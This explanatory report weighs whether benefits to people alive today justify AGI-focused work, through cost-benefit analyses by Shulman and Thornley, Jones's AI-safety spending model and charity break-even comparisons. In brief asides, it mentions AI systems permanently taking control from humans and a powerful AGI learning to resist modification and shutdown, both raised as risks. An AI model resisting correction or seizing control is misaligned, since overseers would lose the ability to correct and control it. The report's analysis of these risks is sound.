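# Whether benefits to people alive today are enough to justify work on AGI

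## What the question asks and how the benefit is calculated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. AI systems have advanced quickly up to 2026, but we can only forecast when one will reach that threshold, if one ever does. Much research, policy, funding and career planning is nevertheless based on the expectation that AGI is coming, or that AI will at least change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did (many writers call such AI "transformative AI"). This report counts all of it as AGI-focused work.

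The best-known defence of work on AGI concerns people who do not exist yet. If AGI caused human extinction, it would also prevent every later life, possibly an enormous number of them. Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a leading moral priority, treat that loss as central to the case for the work. Many people do not share their view, or distrust arguments that rely on trillions of hypothetical lives. For them, the question is whether the benefits to people alive now are enough on their own to justify the work.

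The answer may differ with the kind of work. Safety researchers try to make powerful AI systems do what their developers intend, and to understand how those systems work internally. People in policy, or governance, design the rules, treaties and institutions under which companies and states build AI. Others want to speed AI up because they expect it to cure diseases and lengthen lives. Others prepare for its effects, for instance by planning for job losses or strengthening defences against AI-assisted attacks. These groups can work against one another. Someone who fears a catastrophe may welcome a law that delays AGI by five years, but a patient whose illness an AI-designed drug might have cured may see the delay as a harm.

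### Where the question came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential early statement of the argument from future people in 2003. *Astronomical Waste* estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. Even its most cautious estimate, which assumed ten billion biological humans around each of ten trillion stars, implied that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

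Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk (the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

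Near the end of the paper, Bostrom set future people aside and counted only those already alive. Sudden extinction would then matter because it would cut about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion lives in progress in 2003, a loss of some 240 billion years of life. He put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone who counts only existing people should treat existential risk as very important but not as a concern that overrides all others. He noted that this assumes hardly anyone now living will survive to benefit from very advanced technology. Without that assumption, the speed of technological development starts to matter as well as safety.

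In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, applied ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, but not to AI. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner dismissed superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of more scientific progress.

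Posner's main method was to divide what society spends each year to avoid a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would be about right. At $2 million a life, an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending at the time was about $4 million a year, which would be about right if the annual chance of such a strike were roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

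When Posner priced human extinction, he counted future people as well as the living, doubling the six billion deaths to allow for those who would never be born. Removing the doubling only halves his total, whereas future people supply almost all of the value in Bostrom's main argument. Shulman and Thornley later applied cost-benefit analysis to AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* and named Posner as a precedent.

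### Who counts

The expected benefit of an action can depend heavily on whose lives are counted. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. The donor could give it to a malaria charity and save a child who goes on to live 70 more years, or give it to a group that works against nuclear war and raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives, the second gift is worth ten lives in expectation, ten times as much as the first. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the second gift saves less than a millionth of a life in expectation, even assuming everyone would otherwise have died.

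On what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself a benefit. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have lived happily if her parents had met, but they never did. On a person-affecting view, the fact that Linda never existed does not make the world worse.

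Two such views matter here. Under presentism, only people who exist now count. Under necessitarianism, people count if they will exist whatever we choose to do, even if they have not been born yet.

A girl born in 2035 who would die in a catastrophe in 2050 does not count under presentism, but she does under necessitarianism, as long as she would have been born whether or not anyone worked to prevent the catastrophe. Neither view counts her grandchildren, since they would exist only if the work succeeded.

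The proviso about her birth is hard to meet in practice because, as Bostrom pointed out, any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. A strict necessitarian may therefore count hardly more people than a presentist does. Thornley describes "wide" versions that avoid this by pairing the people born under one choice with different people born under another. On such a version, nearly everyone born before the catastrophe counts.

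For a presentist, who counts only benefits to people alive today, the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on when it would happen. Almost all the victims of a catastrophe five years from now are already alive. In fifty years, many of today's people will have died of other causes and the rest will have fewer years left to lose, so preventing a catastrophe that far off would benefit them much less.

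The calculation can be useful even to someone who accepts neither view. Both have serious critics, and Thornley argues against every variety of person-affecting view in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. But someone who cares about future people can still count the benefits to the living first and treat the result as a minimum. This works for safety research because, if the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify it, the good lives it makes possible later only strengthen the case. The result is not a minimum for speeding up AI, where the interests of the living and of later generations may conflict and counting future people can turn a benefit into a loss.

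### The basic formula

For work that makes a catastrophe less likely, the calculation is short:

expected lives saved = people alive × cut in the probability of catastrophe × share who would die

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, and that a programme cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. The programme then saves 8.2 billion × 0.00001 = 82,000 lives in expectation.

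A percentage point is an absolute change, and confusing it with a relative one can make the estimate badly wrong. If the risk is 5%, cutting it by one percentage point lowers it to 4% and saves 82 million lives in expectation. Cutting it by 1% in relative terms lowers it to 4.95% and saves 4.1 million.

The 82,000 lives are an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the programme saves all 8.2 billion people and a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that it saves nobody. Regulators use the same arithmetic for everyday hazards. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, describes how analysts add up small risk reductions across a population to get a number of "statistical lives". With air pollution, the risks to different people are largely separate, and over a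 large population the deaths avoided will be close to the expected number. A catastrophe is all or nothing, so people who accept the arithmetic for pollution can reasonably hesitate over whether a tiny chance of saving everyone deserves the same weight.

Of the three factors, only the number of people alive is measured, through censuses and population statistics, with an error too small to matter. The share who would die is a judgement about an event that has never happened. Extinction would kill everyone, but existential risk also includes permanent collapses that people survive. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they use a share of 5/9 because the world population is below nine billion. That share would reduce the 82,000 lives to about 46,000.

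The cut in probability is the weakest of the three. It is the difference between the risk with the programme and the risk without it, and no one can observe either. Scientists can track asteroids that come near the Earth and study the craters of past impacts, which is why Parson calls this the only one of Posner's four risks whose probabilities anyone can estimate objectively. There is no such record for AGI. The figures people give for it are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something and are not calculated from observed frequencies or a tested model. A subjective probability can be a careful, well-informed judgement or a guess, and both are used in the formula in the same way.

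The result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on the estimated probability of disaster, as Posner's analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows. Some people feared that its collisions might start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth, though most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Posner valued the collider's net benefits at $400 million. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which made the expected harm about $500 million, more than the benefits. Parson redid the calculation with an upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year, taken from a European assessment. The expected harm fell to $10 million, far less than the benefits.

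Parson also objected that Posner compared spending with the size of a risk instead of asking how much additional spending would reduce it. If nothing can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on lowering its probability is zero, however high that probability is. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe therefore does not by itself justify any particular safety programme.

The formula counts only deaths from one catastrophe, so it leaves out other benefits, such as most of what people hope to gain by preparing for lost jobs. It also doesn't fit the case for speeding AI up, where the main benefit is extra years of life. The natural unit for that benefit is the life-year, which is one year of life for one person. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, based on a life expectancy of roughly 73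 and a median age a little over 30. At 40 years each, the 82,000 lives in the example come to about 3.3 million life-years. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also weights each year by the person's health, so that a year in severe pain counts for less than a year in good health.

### Three standards of "justified"

Suppose now that the programme costs $1 billion. Whether it is justified depends on what one compares it with.

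To judge whether the benefits to its citizens exceed the costs, a government would need to put a price on reducing their risk of death. It uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who could each have their risk of dying over the next year cut by 1 in 100,000, so that the group would expect one fewer death. If they would pay an average of $142 each, the total would be $14.2 million, which is the VSL the US Department of Transportation gives for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists estimate what people would pay from surveys, or from behaviour such as accepting dangerous jobs for extra pay.

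The programme makes the same 1 in 100,000 cut in risk. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 3,300 lives, worth about $47 billion before any discount for benefits that arrive later. By the government standard, this benefit far exceeds the $1 billion cost.

A donor can apply a much stricter test by asking whether the money would do more good at the best alternative charity. The programme saves lives worldwide at about $12,200 each. If a malaria charity can save a child for $4,500, as in Thornley's example, the programme costs nearly three times as much per life saved. The gap is wider per life-year, because the child gains 70 years and the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40. The two standards differ so much because a VSL measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, whereas $4,500 is the cost of saving someone in a place where saving lives is cheap. The VSL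 is more than 3,000 times that cost, so there can be a great deal of work that a government should fund but a donor should not.

Under the looser career standard, AGI-focused work need only be a reasonable use of one person's working life. Suppose the programme employs 1,000 people for ten years. Each accounts for 82 expected lives on average, as many as someone could save by giving the malaria charity about $37,000 a year over the same decade. Few people can give that much, so on these numbers the job looks good. But the next person to join may add much less than the average if others have already done the easiest and most useful parts. People also differ in what they do well. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for someone who counts only existing people, the choice of cause would depend on detailed calculations about where that person could best contribute.

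## The case from government cost-benefit analysis

Governments already spend money to make their citizens less likely to die, and many use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much. Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They look mainly at what the United States would gain, and conclude that it should spend much more on reducing the risk from all three, even if future generations do not matter.

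### The $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley take their risk figures mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. His AGI figure is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AGI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe.

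If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it comes to 1.85% a decade.

A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, kills at least 5/9 of humanity, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the average to about 1%. This is roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

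Some of these steps are imprecise. Ord's AI figure also covers outcomes that people survive, such as AI systems permanently taking control from humans, so it may overstate the risk of death. The assumption that every decade is equally dangerous is doubtful for AI, because most of the danger may lie more than ten years away. Shulman and Thornley accept this, but they expect people to be better prepared for the later risks, which would partly offset this.

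However, the calculated benefits depend on how far the programme cuts the risk, not on the starting level of 1.85%. The starting level matters only for judging whether a cut of that size is believable.

The programme would run for ten years. Against pandemics, it would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause outbreaks, safer laboratories, and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Against nuclear war, it would take American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keep AI out of nuclear command systems. For AI, it would fund safety research and governance work.

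Shulman and Thornley itemise costs of $319.6 billion and allow $400 billion to be safe. Pandemic measures make up about $300 billion of the itemised total. Nuclear measures and AI work would each cost up to $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They mean that if we imagined an enormous set of worlds consistent with everything we know, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the assumption but gives no evidence for it. Nobody has measured the effect, and they acknowledge that a full defence would take more detail than they have room for. The small size of the reduction, about a twentieth of the risk they start from, counts in the assumption's favour.

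The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

The $7 million value of a life and the 7% discount rate both make the programme harder to justify. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range. The 7% rate is the higher of two that the federal office in charge of regulatory review told agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefits come only at the end of the decade.

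On these assumptions, the programme is worth $646 billion and costs $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive, and most of the rest to children born during the decade. Counting only people alive today reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic than 0.1. With that reduction, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. They also leave out the lives saved in other countries and in smaller disasters. If other countries shared the bill, even a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 points could be worth funding.

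The result looks weaker if the government values years of healthy life the way health economists often do. At $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life-year, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it is worth about $206 billion, which is less than the programme as a whole would cost. Shulman and Thornley answer that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation since the mid-1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

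### The AI part on its own

Pandemic measures account for more than nine-tenths of the itemised cost, so the result for the whole programme provides little evidence about whether AI work is worth funding. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost just for preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. AI work has no comparable record of past disasters to help justify it, so it needs its own calculation.

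On the lowest valuation, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. Spending $10 billion on AI therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points (0.1 × 10/646), or 1 in 65,000. If only Americans alive today count, it has to cut the risk by about 0.0019 points, or 1 in 52,000.

For comparison, Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century comes to roughly 1% a decade. The $10 billion would have to remove about 1/700 of that 1%. If the risk over the next decade is ten times lower, the spending would have to remove about 1/70 of it.

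The break-even figure is only the minimum effect the AI work must have to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the work's actual effect separately; they assume a figure of 0.1 points for all the measures together. Many people will still find it easy to believe that ten years of well-funded research and policy work would reach the break-even figure.

It is also an average over the full $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley put spending on AI catastrophe risk at less than $100 million a year, so their budget would increase it at least tenfold. The first extra $100 million might fund excellent projects that lacked money and the last might fund much weaker ones, so a programme could pass a cost-benefit test on average even if its final $1 billion was wasted.

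### Why Shulman and Thornley would stop there

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists against treating the $400 billion as a first step and then pressing the government for far more. They think the usual longtermist argument proves too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even a minuscule cut in existential risk can justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

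Shulman and Thornley give examples of what such a policy might include. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies, cut off from the rest of the world, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut things like pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place because most citizens would withdraw their support.

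Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so policies that pass it seldom cost them much more than it is in their interest to pay. American agencies also know the method well, because presidents since Reagan have required them to use it for major regulations.

Even so, there are reasons governments have not already done this. Someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and politicians win few votes by preventing disasters that most people never think about. Shulman and Thornley see a role here for longtermists, who are willing to campaign for the sake of others.

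They also argue that longtermists would give up little by accepting the limit. In their view, the best ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures achieve less and less. They illustrate these diminishing returns with an engineered pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. If the government halves one of these chances, the overall risk falls by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

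Refuges are an exception. A bunker that shelters a few thousand people would save almost none of the people alive today, but it might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley would let the government pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want them on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, they would provide $1.65 billion annually.

Longtermists can reply that their view does not have to lead to extreme sacrifices. Someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up, just as someone can care equally about people in every country without wanting to tax their neighbours into poverty. People may also want to prevent extinction out of loyalty to earlier generations, and that motive does not require unlimited spending.

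A general belief in limits is a good reply to the charge that longtermism must be extreme, but it doesn't tell an official with a budget how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs. Officials need that figure, and cost-benefit analysis provides it.

### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones considers AI separately and asks what share of its income a country should spend on making it safer. People could use AI to cause mass death, for instance by designing a virus, or a superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

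Jones begins with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of its GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison only limited weight, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

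Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. GDP per person is about $85,000, so removing that risk for everyone would be worth more than the country produces in a year. He builds a model to calculate how much to spend, which depends on how much of the risk the money can remove.

The model follows one typical person. For a period of about ten years, this person divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it does not, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

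u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing the person gets from consumption, and β reduces the value of the future slightly because it comes later. The best choice is the point at which another dollar of safety spending would add exactly as much to expected future wellbeing as it takes away from present wellbeing. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula with three factors:

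s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Jones calculates the share of income the country should spend on AI safety by multiplying three numbers. The first is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he suggests 0.01 as a low value. The second is the risk, which he sets at 1%. The third is the value of life, $10 million, divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, which is about 180. This gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so on these cautious figures the country should spend nearly 2% of its income on AI safety.

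For a fuller answer, Jones needs to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He uses this function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as total spending, Nx, grows, and α sets how quickly. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so spending cannot bring the risk below 0.5%. Jones also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which he describes in slides from August 2025 as lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He chose these values as reasonable starting points and did not estimate them from data on safety research.

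With these inputs, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
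| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The disaster would come after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. When Jones allowed the starting risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

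The 33.1% is the share of combinations that gave zero within the ranges Jones picked, not the probability that safety spending would be pointless. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

Jones also gives a rule for when the country should spend nothing:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

In this rule, ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the risk arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case WTP is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the result would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the starting risk is 0.1%, which gives 0.3.

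The paper later became a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In the published abstract, Jones refers to risks over "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade, and still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

### A problem with the baseline result

The 15.8% in the March 2025 version is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that amount, and would eliminate only two-thirds of that risk.

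The cause appears to be a mismatch in units. Jones counts ten years of safety spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates what the person gives up, even though he measures the value of life in years of consumption.

A simpler calculation avoids the mismatch. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. Spending all of it would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. In Jones's risk function, the first dollars spent reduce risk the most, but even each of those buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With consistent units, T drops out of the rule for spending nothing, and the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is well below one, so the country should spend nothing on Jones's baseline assumptions. The same correction would also reduce the recommended spending to zero in most of his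 10 million runs.

The three-factor formula has the same problem. The 1.8% is right for a one-year programme. Spread over ten years, the same total is 0.18% of income a year. For the United States that is still about $56 billion a year, but this figure depends on the value of 0.01 that Jones suggested for effectiveness.

AI safety spending could still be a good investment after the correction. Jones's baseline is pessimistic about what money can achieve, and his 1% starting risk is lower than the estimates of the AI researchers he cites, whose median answers in a large survey were 5% or 10% depending on the question. At a 5% risk, with everything else the same, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. The case for spending is good if the risk is that high or safety work is a few times more effective than Jones assumes.

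Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending would reduce risk. They assume that $400 billion would cut the combined risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's risk function, the same sum, about 1.3% of American GDP, would cut AI risk by less than 0.005 points. By his function, the $10 billion of AI work would cut it by about 0.0001 points, far short of the 0.0015 needed to break even on Shulman and Thornley's lowest valuation.

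Jones's function may understate what small budgets can achieve. It treats the first $10 billion as hardly more productive than the next $10 billion, although the most promising research would probably get money first. But neither his assumption nor theirs is based on measurements of what safety spending achieves, and choosing one over the other is enough to change whether the AI work passes the cost-benefit test.

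In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give an exact figure but that the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). That claim is much easier to defend than 15.8% because existing spending is so low, but it still requires that there be something useful to spend the money on.

### What the money would buy

In Jones's model, a country can buy safety without slowing AI development. Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, doubts that this is possible. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable economically.

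Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If so, people lose benefits when useful systems arrive later, and a safety budget doesn't include that loss. Jones studied the trade-off between growth and extinction risk in a 2024 paper, but he takes AI development as given in his 2025 model.

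Gans probably goes too far when he says that slowing down is the only option. Shulman and Thornley list other things a government can fund, such as research into how neural networks work internally and better supervision of their training. It is uncertain whether these would remove much of the risk, but they are concrete measures whose costs can be estimated. Jones himself mentions a tax on the chips used for AI to fund safety research. The tax would probably also slow development somewhat.

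Gans also questions the risk itself. He criticises the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill us because it saw us as a threat to its existence. If the AI is economically valuable, he argues, we have no reason to threaten it, so it has no reason to kill us. He concludes that the danger arises only if the AI stops being useful to us.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because people may find an AI system valuable and still want to retrain it or replace it with a better one. Shulman and Thornley point out that a powerful AGI could learn to resist modification as well as shutdown. The argument also leaves out the danger of people using AI to build weapons, which is one of Jones's two concerns. Gans acknowledges that danger and thinks it deserves more attention.

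Lashkari has further doubts about the Covid comparison because both the danger and the remedy are much less clear for AI. During the pandemic, people could see who was dying and roughly what it cost to stay at home. He suggests climate change as another comparison, since its trends are more predictable, and puts American spending on prevention at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. Jones's average of 8.1% would be many times that, for a risk that scientists understand far less well.

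Another of his objections concerns how to decide when nobody knows the probabilities. Jones averages over possible outcomes, but a cautious government might instead judge each policy by the worst probabilities it considers plausible. If the government is unsure only how high the risk is, it would plan for a high one and spend more. If it is also unsure whether safety work has any effect, it would plan for the work achieving nothing and spend less.

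In Jones's model, the country also chooses its level of spending once, at the start. In practice, as Lashkari notes, a government would learn about the danger as AI develops and could change its plans. That makes a modest early programme more attractive than it is in the model, particularly if it produces better evidence about which safety measures work. It is also a reason not to commit a tenth of the economy for a decade based on today's guesses.

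### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Both calculations use prices that come from ordinary dangers such as car accidents and risky jobs. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment in the same volume as Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) asks whether people would pay as much for each life when the danger is extinction. She finds it hard to dispute Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but she tests his figures against what governments have spent on asteroid defence.

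Asteroids are a useful comparison because one could destroy a city or end civilisation, and because a country that deflects one protects everybody else too. The United States began serious work on deflection in 2015, when it funded a mission that knocked a harmless asteroid off course in 2022.

Chevalier estimates that without any defence, the annual chance of an asteroid collision that devastates the United States is about 2.4 in a million. Her rough guess is that the American programme has permanently halved that chance. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives in expectation in a population of 340 million. The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million for each life. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

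The comparison depends on Chevalier's assumption that further spending would have saved lives as cheaply as the first $3 billion did, at $0.75 million each. On that assumption, the government could have bought more safety at the same low price and chose not to. If the next $3 billion would have saved far fewer lives, then the government got a bargain on the first, and its choice would be little evidence of what it was willing to pay. Chevalier acknowledges that worse returns, or continuing monitoring costs, would raise her figure, but she still expects it to be low by the usual standards.

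Spending may be low because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what they would pay. Lashkari also asks whether the two are equivalent. Or people may want more protection but find very small probabilities hard to judge. This second explanation fits better with a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it.

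A third possibility is that each country is waiting for others to pay. Hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends much on asteroid defence, although all countries benefit. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse with AI, because the potential profits are large and immediate. Other countries can use safety research for free if rich countries pay for it. And if rich countries restrict their own AI development, others may take more risks to get ahead, which would undo some of the gain in safety.

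This matters for Shulman and Thornley's calculation as well as Jones's. They argue that the United States would benefit enough to pay for the programme alone, without waiting for other countries. But that holds only if the programme still cuts the risk by as much as they assume after other countries have reacted to it. This is less of a problem for research that anyone can use than for limits on American companies.

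Low spending on asteroids doesn't show that low spending is right. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect catastrophes, so they would expect past budgets to imply a low value for each life. Someone who thinks those budgets reflect what Americans want can value each life at $0.75 million instead of $7 million. The $400 billion programme would then have benefits worth about $69 billion, clearly less than it costs. At the same value per life, the AI part would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, or 1 in 7,000.

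## The comparison with the best global health charities

A government can justify spending millions of dollars to prevent one death among its citizens, but a donor can usually save a life for far less. GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four health programmes in poor countries. According to *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, the average cost of saving a life with the money GiveWell directed to these programmes from 2022 to 2024 was $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 for cash payments to parents who get their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

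If saving a life costs about $5,000, the $10 million that Jones puts on one American life would save 2,000 people. Much of the debate over this gap has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. One post there, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), uses Jones's paper to argue that the United States should spend at least 3,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world spent in 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A reader replied that health charities would save far more lives with the same money, and with much more certainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was trying to persuade policymakers by using values they already accept.

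Unlike an official with a budget for protecting Americans, a donor can spend money on mosquito nets in Nigeria instead of safety work. The donor therefore needs to know how much safety work would have to achieve to do better than the nets.

### The break-even

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to health charities saves 200,000 people. The same money spent on AI would have to cut the probability of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points, or about 1 in 41,000, to save as many people in expectation. This figure is 200,000 divided by the world's population of 8.2 billion.

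This standard is stricter than the government's. An American agency that valued a life at $10 million, with no discount for later benefits, could justify spending $1 billion to save 100 Americans, which would require cutting the risk by only 0.00003 percentage points. The donor's break-even is 80 times as high. The agency would spend 2,000 times as much per life as the donor, but the donor counts everyone in the world, about 25 times as many people as the agency does.

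The break-even rises if the donor counts years of life instead of lives. In Thornley's example, a child saved from malaria lives 70 more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. Safety work would then have to cut the risk by 0.0043 points for each $1 billion. If the child has only 60 years left, which may be more realistic where malaria kills the most children, the figure falls to 0.0037.

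The health charities also have stronger evidence behind them. GiveWell cites many high-quality studies for most of its programmes, while nobody has run a trial of whether AI safety work prevents extinction. A donor who wants strong evidence as well as a low expected cost therefore has a further reason to choose the health charities.

### Lewis's estimate

In 2018 the doctor Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, published what he believed was the first estimate of how much existing people gain per dollar from work against extinction. It covers extinction from any cause, including AI, and uses these assumptions:

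- The world has 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.
- The risk of extinction is 1% over the century and the same every year, so it is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- A project that costs $1 billion a year lowers the risk by 1% in relative terms, from 1% to 0.99% over the century. Lewis borrowed this assumption from work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

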